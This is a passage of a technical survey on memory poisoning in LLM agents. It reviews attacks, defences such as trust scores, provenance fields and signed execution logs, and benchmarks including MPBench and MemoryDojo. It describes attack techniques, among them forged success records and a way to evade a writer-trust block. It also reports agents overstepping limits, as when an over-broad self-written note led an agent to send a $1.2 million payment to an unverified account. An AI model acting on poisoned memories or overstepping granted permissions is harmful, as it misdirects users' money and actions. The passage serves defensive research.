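Sunil and colleagues, who repeated the MINJA attack on a health-records agent, also built a defence against it. Their system scores each candidate memory between 0 and 1. A guard model checks whether the agent's code is safe, whether it fits the question and whether the answer is right, and each failed check lowers the score. The system also looks for known poisoning phrases and can rerun the code in isolation. The agent stores the memory only if the score is high enough. When the agent later searches its memory, the system lowers the scores of older entries and ignores any that fall below a threshold.

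Sunil and colleagues tested the defence with 101 attack queries, once on GPT-4o-mini and once on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Model | Memories scored | Rejected | Stored | Poisoned entries stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 23 (mean score 0.28) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 151 | 69 (mean score 0.35) | 82 (all scored 1.0) | 54 |

In one run, GPT-4o-mini never gave a score above 0.4, so the agent stored nothing, not even the harmless entries, and got no benefit from having a memory. In the other, Gemini let in 54 poisoned entries, about two-thirds of everything stored. Gemini gave every stored entry the same score, whether poisoned or harmless, so a better threshold would not have helped.

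Sunil and colleagues blame the model's overconfidence in well-phrased requests. This can't be the whole explanation, because the defence's keyword filter was supposed to catch a marker word in the poisoned entries, and the paper does not explain why the filter failed. The score also depends partly on comparing the agent's answer with the correct one from the dataset, which a working hospital would not have.

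The experiments hardly tested the decay of old scores. The GPT-4o-mini run left no entries in memory to decay, and in the Gemini run a simulated search with a threshold of 0.5 removed none of the 82 entries. Decay depends on an entry's age, not on whether it is true, so a poisoned entry that starts with a score of 1.0 would outlast a legitimate one of the same age that starts at 0.6.

### Scoring the writer

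Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory system that several agents share on one computer. It scores the agent that writes a memory, based on how that agent has behaved. Every writer starts with a trust of 1.0, and each signal about its behaviour changes the score:

$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \delta \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 0.01n}$$

Here $t_i$ is the current trust, $\delta$ is the size of the signal, and $n$ is the number of signals so far. Consistent writing adds 0.01, a contradictory write subtracts 0.02, and flagged content subtracts 0.03. The fraction shrinks as $n$ grows, so each new signal changes trust less for a writer with a long record. Once trust falls below 0.3, the system stops the writer from adding or deleting memories.

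If the system flags everything a new writer stores, the first flagged write lowers the writer's trust by 0.03, but the 27th lowers it by only about 0.024. Trust is 0.304 after 26 flagged writes and 0.280 after 27, so the system blocks the writer after the 27th. If the writer had first earned 100 good signals, with trust capped at 1.0, the system would block it after 53 flagged writes.

An attacker could avoid the block. If each consistent write counts as one signal, four of them more than make up for one flagged write, so the trust of a writer who keeps to that ratio never falls near 0.3. Bad memories written before a block also stay in the store. The system records who wrote each memory, which helps an operator find the bad ones, but a writer's trust does not yet affect how their memories rank in a search.

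The published evaluation tests a different formula, in which trust starts at 0.667 and is the share of all evidence so far that is good. In simulations of 200 operations per agent, honest agents reached about 0.945, and one that constantly poisoned the memory fell to 0.048. An agent that turned hostile halfway through fell from 0.902 to 0.249. These results depend on bad writes being recognised, and Bhardwaj does not report how reliably the system recognises them. The record of the shop's outage refund is accurate, so the system would have no reason to lower the writer's trust.

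### Capping trust by source

Wording is a poor basis for trust because an attacker controls it. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, had a model score claims by how confident they sounded. False claims scored 0.25 on average when hedged and 0.96 when phrased with authority. Singh wrote the claims and built the scorer, so the test shows that such a scorer can be fooled, but not how often this happens in real systems.

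Memory systems also accidentally make claims sound more certain when they drop phrases such as "she thinks". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that marking these claims as uncertain did not stop agents from making harmful decisions.

Singh limits the damage with a second score:

$$r = \min(r_{source},\ r_{content})$$

The source score depends on the channel a claim came through, such as a user's message or a web page. Hedged wording can lower a claim's score, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's score.

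Singh's memory system uses $r$ as a weight, not as a pass mark. For each fact, it keeps a probability for every candidate value and updates these when a new claim arrives. If there are two candidates, each claim multiplies the odds in favour of its own value by

$$\frac{r}{1-r}$$

A claim with a trust of 0.9 multiplies the odds by nine, and one with a trust of 0.5 leaves them unchanged. A claim with a trust of 0.2 multiplies them by a quarter, so each repetition lowers them further. Singh tested this by sending false claims through a channel with a trust of 0.2, against four true, trusted claims. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the false value won.

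| How the memory decides | 1 false claim | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest claim wins | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The most frequent claim wins | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust depends on wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust is capped by source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Singh reports that the protection holds against any number of false claims if the channel's score is at most 0.5, but fails above about 0.55. At a score of 0.55, each claim multiplies the odds by 1.22, so fifty claims multiply them by more than 20,000.

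The limit of 0.5 appears to apply only when there are two candidates. With $k$ candidates, the formula spreads the remaining $1-r$ over the other $k-1$, so repetition helps a false claim whenever $r$ is greater than $1/k$. With ten candidates, a channel scored at 0.2 could win by repetition. The system adds a candidate whenever it sees a new value, so an attacker might weaken the defence by first submitting several made-up values. Singh does not report testing this.

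The cap also limits the influence of true information. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel scored at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent on average, and to 21 per cent where the other evidence was noisiest.

All these tests used synthetic data and source scores assigned in advance. A real system would need a rule for assigning the scores. *MemSentry* (2026) gives unverified outsiders 0, verified insiders 1, and both verified outsiders and unverified insiders 0.5. A verified supplier would therefore score 0.5, and Singh's system would give its correction no weight when there are two candidates.

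### Carrying the source through summaries and tools

The cap stops working once a claim loses its source label. When Singh routed the false claims through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data, the claims took on the tool's high score and the attack succeeded every time. It never succeeded when the simulation kept the claims' original low score, but Singh did not build the software that would track that score.

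Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often the source of a memory gets lost. In one test on AgentDojo tasks, an agent using summaries by a small Qwen model carried out the attacker's action in only 8.3 per cent of cases, but 99.0 per cent of the summaries presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that an agent's memory labels its sources correctly.

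Their defence stores the source in a separate field that the summarising model cannot change. It ranks sources from unknown and external, through trusted tools and the user's history, to confirmation by the user and the system itself. A claim $q$ in a summary can have no more authority than its least trusted source:

$$\text{auth}(q) \preceq \min\{\text{auth}(o) : o \in \text{supp}(q)\}$$

Here $\text{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support the claim. The same rule applies to tools, so a trusted tool's output counts as external if the tool reads a web page.

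Suppose the agent reads on a web page that the shop's returns warehouse has moved to Leeds, and its summary is only "returns go to Leeds". The separate field still marks the summary as external. The agent may use it as background information, but a fixed rule stops the agent from sending a parcel there until the user confirms the address.

In the tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got through, and the defence allowed nearly all the confirmed ones. The tests made this result easy to achieve, because every legitimate high-risk action had a recorded confirmation, no malicious one did, and the defence decides by reading that record.

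Xu and colleagues also tested simpler versions, which failed. When they wrote the source into the summary and removed the fixed rule, attacks still succeeded in 96.7 to 100 per cent of cases on the synthetic tasks. When they asked a model to work out the source from the text, a strict version blocked every legitimate action and a permissive one let through 98.4 per cent of attacks.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) also keeps the source label when information passes through summaries and tools. It adds a rule that the agent may act on outside information if at least two independent trusted sources support it, or if the user approves that particular action. In the warehouse example, the shop's own address register and the courier's records could together confirm the move.

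Louck tested eight models against three ways of disguising a source: a summary, a trusted tool that repeats the content, and several copies that appear to confirm one another. The attacks succeeded 68 per cent of the time with no defence or with trust scoring, and never with Louck's system, which also allowed every legitimate action that had enough support. The trust-scoring baseline accepted a memory if any supporting item looked harmless. Louck cites SuperLocalMemory as an example of this approach, but that system scores writers, so the 68 per cent figure does not measure its performance.

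In a related test, the share of tasks completed fell from 96 to 77 per cent when there was no way to earn trust. If two trusted sources aren't available, the user has to confirm the action, and Louck does not know how often this would happen in practice.

### Checking what the agent did

Some false memories concern the agent's own past. In the attack by Karamchandani and colleagues, forged entries lead the agent to believe it has already done a safety check, so it skips the check. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) describes a defence that, unlike SENTINEL, looks for evidence that the check took place and ignores the wording of the entries.

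Suppose the shop's agent must look up a purchase before it pays a refund and, according to a memory, it has already looked up this one. When the agent proposes to skip the lookup, ordinary code outside the model searches a separate log for a lookup of the same purchase. The agent may skip the step only if the code finds one.

Only the code that carries out the agent's actions can write to this log. Each entry ends with a code that depends on the entry before it:

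$$m_i = \text{HMAC}_k(a_i \,\|\, x_i \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, m_{i-1})$$

Here $a_i$ is the action, $x_i$ is its subject (such as the purchase), $s_i$ is the step number, and $m_{i-1}$ is the previous code. HMAC is a standard function that combines these with a secret key $k$. Anyone who adds or changes an entry without the key breaks the chain, and the system then no longer allows the agent to skip the step.

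Rahman and Kim tested forged memories, reworded to get past SENTINEL, on three kinds of task. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of legitimate skips that the agent still made.

| Defence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Legitimate skips kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99 | 44 | 99–100 |
| SENTINEL | 99 | 99 | 43 | 66–67 |
| Dropping unusual entries | 85 | 85 | 43 | 100 |
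| Signed entries | 99 | 99 | 44 | 98–100 |
| Always doing the check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99–100 |

Proof-of-Execution Memory never stopped the agent from skipping a check that the log showed was already done. It is no safer here than always doing the check, but it saves the agent from repeating work. This matters if the check is slow or requires a person, but a shop might simply repeat a quick database lookup. Rahman and Kim also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. As with Wang and colleagues' similar claim, the evidence comes mainly from one weaker model.

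Searching a log of 1,000 events took 1.46 milliseconds, or 0.12 per cent of the time for one model call. With 100,000 events it took about 150 milliseconds, because the system rechecks the whole chain of entries each time. Rahman and Kim suggest checking only the new entries, which would keep the time roughly constant. They measured a log held in the computer's working memory, so using permanent storage would take longer.

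The defence covers only the steps the operator has chosen to protect. Log entries also never expire, so a lookup in March would let the agent skip the lookup for the same purchase in October, even if someone had refunded the purchase in between.

### When a trusted writer is compromised

If an attacker takes over a supplier's tool that the shop trusts, signatures do not help, because a false claim can carry a valid signature (*MutMem*, 2026). In Rahman and Kim's tests, where the attacker controlled an authorised writer, signing entries gave no real protection on any model.

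A source cap has the same weakness, because the tool keeps its high score. In Xu and colleagues' system, forging 10 per cent of user confirmations let 8.8 per cent of attacks through. SuperLocalMemory would block the tool if it flagged enough of the tool's bad writes, but a long good record would delay this.

Requiring two sources gives better protection. Louck tested what happens when trusted sources support the attacker's claim.

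| Compromised sources | Sources required | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | Two | 0 |
| Two independent | Two | 67 |
| Two that share a data source, counted separately | Two | 67 |
| Two that share a data source, counted as one | Two | 0 |
| Two independent | Three | 0 |

The operator therefore has to know which sources depend on each other, a problem that the source-diversity gate for skills also faced.

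Proof-of-Execution Memory withstands a hijacked memory writer because the writer can't access the log. It fails if the attacker gets the secret key or can trigger the real action.

### A true memory above the threshold

Singh's cap can also be used to decide which memories to store. Suppose the shop's agent stores a memory only if the lower of its two scores is at least 0.5. The scores below are made up for illustration.

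| Memory | Content score | Source score | Trust | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web page confidently claims that the returns warehouse has moved | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Hold back |
| A verified manager reports a refund without a receipt during the outage | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Admit |

Both decisions are reasonable, because the web claim may be false and the refund record is true. The problem comes when the agent reflects on the record and writes the rule "refunds need no receipt", which inherits the manager's source score of 0.9. If the rule's wording scores 0.95, its trust is also 0.9 and the gate admits it. A threshold above 0.9 would reject both the rule and the manager's accurate report.

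*Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that a source label does not show whether a memory is true. *Memory Is a Derivation* argues that a check must test whether the evidence supports the full meaning of what the agent stores. The refund rule would fail this check even though its evidence is true, because the outage record supports paying refunds without receipts only when the sales system is down and a manager approves.

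Source scores can stop some over-generalised rules. In Obsessive Experience Poisoning, the misleading stories come from an ordinary user. If the shop scored customers at 0.3, a rule drawn from their stories would inherit that score and the gate would hold it back. The agent would no longer trust a lesson more just because it wrote it. But it would also learn much less from honest customers, and the gate would still admit a rule based on the manager's report. Louck acknowledges that the system can block a payment whose details came from an untrusted source but does not prevent biased answers that result from reflection on correct experiences.

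Proof-of-Execution Memory could also catch the refund rule if the shop made the purchase lookup a protected step. When the agent proposed to skip the lookup, the log would show no lookup for this customer, so the agent would have to do one. In the next outage, however, the system would require a lookup that the agent couldn't complete, unless the shop also accepted a manager's approval instead. The log doesn't protect against a rule that makes the agent add needless steps or refuse legitimate requests, because such a rule doesn't lead the agent to skip anything.

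Source and execution checks can handle such cases only if the rule includes the condition that limits its scope. That condition needs the same protection as a source label, because a summary can remove either one. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which memory consolidation kept a claim but erased the limits on who could act on it.

The design by Xu and colleagues allows for something similar. It can tie a user's confirmation to a particular action and limit it by date or amount, so approval of one refund need not authorise the next. However, they tested only simple yes-or-no confirmations. A protected field can preserve a limit on what a confirmation covers only if a person or the agent has first worked out that limit.

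## What the memory-poisoning benchmarks measure

The designers of most of these defences chose their own test attacks, so the results are hard to compare. A benchmark gives everyone the same test cases and scoring. MPBench and MemoryDojo, both from 2026, follow an attack on memory from when the agent reads the attacker's text until it acts on that text in a later session. They measure well how far planted content gets through these stages. Neither would count the shop's refund rule as a failure, because every attack they score begins with text that somebody planted to misuse the agent.

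### Four routes into memory

MPBench comes from a study by Dash and colleagues. They first sort the ways agents write to long-term memory into four "write channels", based on what triggers the write and what determines the stored text.

| Channel | What sets off the write | What determines the text |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | The agent reads an instruction to save something | The instruction |
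| Standing policy | New content arrives, and the system prompt tells the agent to keep useful information | The model's judgement |
| Compaction | The conversation grows too long, or the session ends | The summarising model and its prompt |
| Experience to procedure | The agent notices that it has completed a new workflow or recovered from an error | The agent's judgement that the steps are reusable |

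The shop's agent could save the outage refund through its standing policy, and could also turn the refund into a skill through the last channel.

The attacker in MPBench can only place text in web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs. He can't read or edit the memory, change the system prompt or pose as the user. MPBench also leaves out memories shared by several users, so it doesn't cover the setting of Obsessive Experience Poisoning.

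### Nine weaknesses

Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses that make the channels exploitable. Two are in the model:

- It reads all its input as one stream of text, so it can take data for an instruction.
- It can't reliably tell which source a piece of text came from.

Two are in the prompts:

- Policies on what to save are vague, such as "important information".
- Compaction prompts don't ask the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

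The other five are in the surrounding software:

- Nothing checks a memory between the decision to store it and the storage itself.
- All sources share one input.
- An outsider can bring on compaction by supplying long text.
- Nobody inspects a new skill before it goes into use.
- Agents that refine their own skills treat every step that ran without an error as validated.

The last of these also affects honest mistakes. If the shop's agent pays a refund without a receipt and gets no error message, the payment counts as further support for the rule.

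The list comes from an analysis of how agents work. Dash and colleagues did not test its items separately by removing one weakness at a time and seeing which attacks then failed. Each test case also has only one follow-up session, so the experiments can't show a skill getting worse as the agent refines it.

### Six attacks on two agents

The benchmark has 3,240 attack cases in seven kinds of work, including email, files, calendars and web browsing. The model Llama 3.1 70B wrote them from templates. They fall into six classes:

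- **Direct command:** outside content tells the agent to save something.
- **Conditional command:** the content tells the agent to save something once the user gives an ordinary reply of agreement.
- **Repetition:** the content repeats a claim until the summarising model takes it to be important.
- **False fact:** the content presents an untruth as normal knowledge or as a user's preference.
- **Forged success:** the content imitates a record of a task that went well.
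- **Skill step:** the agent works through a task containing a harmful step and saves the whole procedure as a skill.

Dash and colleagues call the first three "strong-signal attacks", because their text has recognisable patterns, and the others "weak-signal attacks". They ran the cases on OpenClaw and HERMES, an agent from Nous Research that creates skills by itself. Both used gpt-oss-120b.

After each session, a language model judged whether the memory held the attacker's instruction. Dash and colleagues call the resulting figure the "attack success rate", but it is an adoption rate. The agent then received a related request in a new session. Their "retrieval success rate" is the share of stored instructions that the agent reflected in its response. The table gives both rates as percentages.

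| Attack | Stored, OpenClaw | Stored, HERMES | Followed if stored, OpenClaw | Followed if stored, HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 18.25 | 42.67 | 44.23 | 86.33 |
| Conditional command | 67.89 | 76.00 | 13.79 | 92.76 |
| Repetition | 45.10 | 85.17 | 11.31 | 69.86 |
| False fact | 8.33 | 64.50 | 5.93 | 42.12 |
| Forged success | 31.67 | 73.33 | 11.72 | 35.45 |
| Skill step | not applicable | 58.33 | not applicable | 61.67 |

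The headline success rate of 50.46 per cent is the average storage rate across both agents. Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives the share of cases in which the agent stored the instruction and then followed it. This share averages about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent writes to and reads from memory. HERMES saves more under its standing policy. It compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, and an attacker's text helps it reach that limit. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it initiates a search, so some of its rates may be low because it never retrieved the poisoned entry.

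The explanation is plausible, but the two agents differ in several ways at once. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment, which varied writing, management and retrieval separately across 11 models. The balance between usefulness and risk changed nonlinearly as the writing rules varied, and changes to retrieval affected usefulness and risk jointly. This supports the idea of a trade-off, but the risk of poisoning need not rise in proportion to how much an agent stores.

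MPBench may also understate some risks. In the email, Slack and web cases, the agent received the attacker's text with a label marking it as external and an instruction not to trust it, warnings that deployed agents often don't get.

### How the prompt-injection filters did

Dash and colleagues ran four prompt-injection filters on the test inputs as supplied, then ran three of them again after retraining or adapting them to memory poisoning. The table shows the percentage of attacks each filter caught and the percentage of harmless inputs it wrongly flagged.

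| Filter | Attacks caught, as supplied | Harmless flagged, as supplied | Attacks caught, adapted | Harmless flagged, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 0.33 | 47.67 | 5.33 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 53.33 | not tested | not tested |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 45.00 | 61.00 | 8.67 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 1.00 | 61.60 | 2.67 |

DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more than twice as often as attacks. PromptArmor did best, but it runs on Llama 3.1 70B, the model that wrote the test cases. It is unclear whether that helped. Nearly all the percentages are consistent with a sample of 300 attacks and 300 harmless inputs, far fewer than the benchmark contains.

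Dash and colleagues conclude that the filters' weakness is structural because retraining did not meaningfully improve them, but their detailed results are more mixed. On weak-signal attacks, retraining raised PIGuard's detection rate from 18.34 to 46.66 per cent, and CommandSans's false alarms fell by more than 36 points. Training on the right examples evidently helps, though every filter still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks.

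They recommend moving the defence to the point when an agent writes to memory. A system could restrict what the agent is authorised to store, record where each entry came from, and examine stored entries before the agent retrieves them. They did not build or test such a system.

### MemoryDojo's sessions

A single follow-up request can't show how long a bad memory lasts or whether it spreads. *MemoryDojo* therefore puts the agent through a series of up to 60 task sessions. The agent reads memory before each session and updates it afterwards. In a session $\tau_t$ it works on one user request, and each action it takes produces an observation $o$, such as the text of an email. The attacker adds a text $p$ to one observation, once:

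$$\tilde{o}_{t_0,i} = o_{t_0,i} \parallel p$$

Here $t_0$ is the session, $i$ is the observation within it, and $\parallel$ means that $p$ is appended to the original text. The attacker does nothing after adding $p$. Every session starts with a fresh context, so $p$ can influence later sessions only through memory. A function $\psi(\tau_t)$ is 1 if the agent's actions and reply carry out the attacker's aim, and 0 otherwise. The aims include sending a certain email, transferring ten dollars to a certain account and recommending a certain hotel.

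The benchmark combines AgentDojo tasks into 155 series, called trajectories. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one domain, such as banking or travel. Another 31 mix four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed series after the agent has stored about 48 harmless conversations. The developers replayed each series beforehand to check that no task made a later one impossible.

They compared five memory systems:

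- A-MEM stores linked notes.
- Graphiti stores a graph of facts about people and things.
- Letta has several levels of memory, one of which the agent always sees.
- Mem0 stores extracted facts.
- Memora stores facts with links to the episodes behind them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ran the agents in all the settings. GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash ran them in the single-domain series.

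### From storage to later tasks

*MemoryDojo* has two measures of harm. One is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim at least once after the insertion. The other is the share of all later tasks on which it does so:

$$\text{BRT} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{t>t_{0,j}} \psi(\tau_{j,t})}{\sum_j (T_j - t_{0,j})}$$

where $T_j$ is the number of sessions in run $j$. If an agent obeys on two of ten later tasks, the run counts as affected, but only a fifth of its tasks do.

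The table gives results in per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna in the single-domain series. The number before each arrow is for an ordinary attack text, and the number after it is for a text that another model repeatedly revised for that memory system, using feedback from a separate set of simulated tasks.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved on later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
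| A-MEM | 98.92 → 97.85 | 89.84 → 93.37 | 21.02 → 44.01 | 45.70 → 70.97 |
| Graphiti | 98.39 → 100 | 33.43 → 30.61 | 7.76 → 9.31 | 24.73 → 30.11 |
| Letta | 98.92 → 95.70 | 64.88 → 72.21 | 15.30 → 46.26 | 16.67 → 50.54 |
| Mem0 | 60.75 → 77.42 | 56.70 → 71.65 | 7.90 → 21.02 | 14.52 → 39.78 |
| Memora | 97.85 → 98.92 | 86.18 → 92.81 | 20.38 → 29.76 | 38.71 → 66.67 |

Four of the five systems stored the attacker's text almost every time, so adoption is a poor measure of which one is safer. Graphiti was the least affected, mainly because of how it retrieves memories. In one banking run, it had stored the attacker's text word for word, but a search returned only extracted facts, which did not include the text.

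Memora shows how retrieving a harmless memory can also bring in a harmful one. A search may return an ordinary fact, and the system then adds the episode linked to it. In one run, that episode contained the attacker's text. A validator that inspected only the facts matching the request would have missed it.

The retrieval column is not comparable with the "retrieval success rate" in MPBench. *MemoryDojo* counts any later task for which the text appears among the retrieved memories, whether or not the agent follows it, whereas MPBench counts cases in which the agent follows an instruction already known to be in memory. Agents often retrieve the text without following it. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta supplied the text on every later task, but the agent carried out the text's aim on only 15.09 per cent of them.

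The table compares complete systems, which also differ in how much they retrieve. Mem0 returns up to 20 results and A-MEM only five, so the table can't show whether storing facts is safer than storing notes.

### Copies, other domains and fuller memories

The attacker's text often spread to other memory entries. An agent that obeys a stored instruction may record what it did, and that record becomes a second copy. With A-MEM and the revised text, 62.84 per cent of the retrievals that contained the attacker's content included at least one entry written or rewritten after the original. Deleting only the original would have left those entries in place. Ahad and colleagues had the same problem when they removed a false policy.

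When the series mixed domains, agents seldom carried out the attacker's aim outside the domain the attacker had chosen. A-MEM agents did so on 22.34 per cent of tasks in the chosen domain and 3.54 per cent of tasks elsewhere. Graphiti agents never did so elsewhere.

Harmless conversations stored beforehand weakened the attack further. Letta had been the most affected system in the mixed series, with 14.29 per cent of later tasks affected, and its rate fell to zero across 124 runs. Memora's rate fell from 8.44 to 5.32 per cent, but 45.16 per cent of its runs still included at least one harmful action. Sunil and colleagues also found that a few legitimate memories made MINJA much less effective.

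The developers tested no defences and leave that to future work. Filling the memory with ordinary material lowered retrieval for all five systems but hardly changed storage, which suggests that a validator that acts only when the agent writes to memory would get little help from this material.

### Attacks that wait

A test that ends after the first session can miss an attack that takes effect only in a later one. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied this delay in 2,614 simulated attack runs. The colleague describes the work in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* and, at greater length, in Stuff.

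The runs covered four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Evaluations that examined one step at a time could miss slow drift and backdoor triggers until their effects appeared in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack succeeded, a pattern the researchers call non-monotonic. A tester who saw the improvement might have stopped too early.

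The account in Stuff gives no success rates and doesn't name the models or memory systems, so it shows that such attacks can escape notice but not how often. All 2,614 runs were attacks, so the account also doesn't show how many harmless runs would have raised an alarm under the same kind of monitoring.

In *MemoryDojo*, agents exposed to the revised attack texts carried out the attacker's aim in the first session in 4 to 26 per cent of runs, depending on the memory system. They did so at least once in later sessions in 30 to 71 per cent of runs. Part of the increase comes from having more chances to fail, but the rate per later task was also higher than the first-session rate for each of the five systems.

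*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of memory from the effect of changing tasks. The researchers saved copies of an agent's memory at different points and gave the agent the same test requests with each copy and with no memory. Agents with memory broke safety rules more often than agents without it, and the rate tended to rise as memory accumulated from independent interactions. The method could also reveal harm from ordinary experience, because it doesn't depend on finding one planted text.

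### Would the refund rule count as a failure?

A benchmark for inputs that are valid in context needs records that are true and harmless where they appear, later tasks on which a lesson drawn from those records is wrong, and harmless lessons that a good validator should keep.

| | MPBench | *MemoryDojo* | Calgary study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack items that are true and harmless in themselves | None | None | Not reported |
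| Score for over-generalised rules | No | No | Not reported |
| Harmless material | 2,997 cases, used to count false alarms | Ordinary tasks and stored conversations | Not reported |
| Harmless lessons tested outside their scope | No | No | Not reported |

Every attack case in MPBench has one of six harmful goals, such as stealing passwords or bypassing a security check. The cases most similar to the refund example are the forged successes, which look like genuine records but describe events that never happened.

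The outage refund would belong among the harmless cases, some of which contain information that the agent is right to save. A filter that let it through would get credit. Dash and colleagues use these cases only to count false alarms, so their benchmark would not test whether the agent later pays refunds without receipts on ordinary days.

Skill attacks come close to the problem of scope because an agent may load a broad skill for every similar task, as Dash and colleagues note. But the score doesn't depend on how broad the skill is. Each case has one expected memory, and the judge checks whether the stored text gives the same directive. To catch an over-generalised rule, the judge would also need the narrower lesson that the evidence supports. It could then distinguish "refunds need no receipt" from "refunds need no receipt during an outage".

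The least harmful of the attacker's goals in *MemoryDojo* is to make the agent recommend a hotel. The recommendation harms nobody by itself and might even be good advice, but the agent makes it because an outsider told it to. The function $\psi$ depends only on the agent's actions and replies, not on whether the circumstances justified them. Paying a refund without a receipt is the same action during an outage and on a normal day, so $\psi$ would give both the same score. The ordinary task-success checks might catch the wrong refund, but it would only slightly lower the completion rate, which also reflects failures with other causes.

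The mixed-domain results show how often an unwanted instruction reaches unrelated tasks. They don't test over-generalisation, because an over-generalised rule may never leave its own domain. The shop's rule, for example, goes wrong on other refunds.

In the Calgary study, slow drift may have included steps that were each acceptable on their own, but Stuff doesn't say whether it did. The article's example is a planted note saying that a certain person's requests "have already been approved". A true note about one approved request could mislead the agent in the same way if the agent applied it to the next request.

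Despite these gaps, some benchmark may still cover the problem. *MemSecBench* (2026) also measures the repair of a poisoned memory, and it cites MemEvoBench, a benchmark for safety risks from the "misevolution" of memory. Other work uses entries that look harmless individually. *MemoryDojo* cites a study called MemPoison, separate from the attack of the same name on systems that reword memories, in which filters admitted records that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together or met a later trigger. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites MemCollusion, an attack that combines innocuous fragments into a harmful whole. In both cases, the harm depends on a combination of memories or on a trigger, whereas the rule drawn from the outage refund is wrong on the next ordinary day without either.

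## How to test whether a validator handles context

MPBench and *MemoryDojo* do not test whether a validator would stop the shop's refund rule. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published experiment, described in *The Memory Trap*. They gave agents only harmless experiences, let them write their own notes, and then set them tasks where those notes no longer applied.

A user asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some old test results and told it not to bother checking first. The agent saved a note that this user does not want to confirm actions. In a later simulated task, it sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten trials. Without the note, it queried the account every time. Across four sets of high-stakes tasks, such notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1 per cent to between 66 and 81 per cent for Sonnet 4.6,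 and to between 35 and 58 per cent for Opus 4.7.

Liang and colleagues tested agents, not validators, and none of their later tasks fell within the scope where the notes properly applied. A validator that deleted every memory would score perfectly on such tasks. Researchers have tried several parts of a fuller test separately, but no published study appears to have combined them.

### The same lesson with and without its condition

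Liang and colleagues' definition, like the one behind SkillPoison, compares the situations where a lesson is valid with those where the agent uses it. They add a third set, the situations that the stored memory covers as written. If the agent's error falls inside this set, the memory was too broad; otherwise, the agent applied it beyond its wording. A validator that reads memories could catch the first error but not the second.

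To test whether a validator handles context, a tester can use two matched rules, "refunds need no receipt" and "refunds need no receipt if the sales system is down and a manager approves". The tester gives the same agent one rule at a time and tries each rule inside and outside its proper scope. The table shows what an agent would do if it followed each rule exactly as written.

| Stored rule | Outage, manager approves | Ordinary day, no approval |
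|---|---|---|
| Without the condition | Pays, correctly | Pays, wrongly |
| With the condition | Pays, correctly | Asks for proof, correctly |

The validator should accept the second rule and reject or narrow the first. The two rules share a subject and a source, so only the condition can justify treating them differently. A validator that accepts both misses the difference in scope, and one that rejects both may be rejecting anything unusual. The score should count a pair as correct only when both decisions are correct, because scoring each rule separately would mark a validator that rejects everything as correct on half the rules.

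Liang and colleagues used such a pair only to illustrate their theory. In their experiments, they compared the agents' notes with full transcripts of the same sessions. A model judge rated 93 per cent of 599 notes about permission as broader than the user's instruction. But notes rated at or below the middle of the five-level breadth scale still led to unsafe actions 79.1 per cent of the time, compared with 86.0 per cent for the broadest notes. Testers therefore have to run the agent, not just read its notes. Some of the narrower notes may still have been broader than the original permission, a possibility that a matched pair would rule out.

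Adding a condition to a rule could also make an agent more cautious in general. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, propose a control for this but have not run it. They would compare three versions of the same rules: unchanged, with a general reminder to check the new task, and with specific conditions. If the reminder worked as well as the conditions, the conditions would probably be working by making the agent more cautious.

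### Tasks that separate rival rules

Testing an agent on the original refund cannot show which rule it has learned, because every plausible rule allows that refund. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) describes a tool for finding out how far a saved permission reaches. The tool keeps every rule that fits the answers so far and suggests the request that divides those rules most evenly. A tester could choose refund tasks the same way.

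| Rule the agent may have learned | Outage, no approval | Ordinary day, approval | Ordinary day, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No receipt, ever | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| No receipt in an outage | Pays | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| No receipt if a manager approves | Does not pay | Pays | Does not pay |
| No receipt if both hold | Does not pay | Does not pay | Does not pay |

The last column is the most obvious test, but it exposes only the broadest rule. The first two tasks together identify all four.

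### Contrast sets and metamorphic testing

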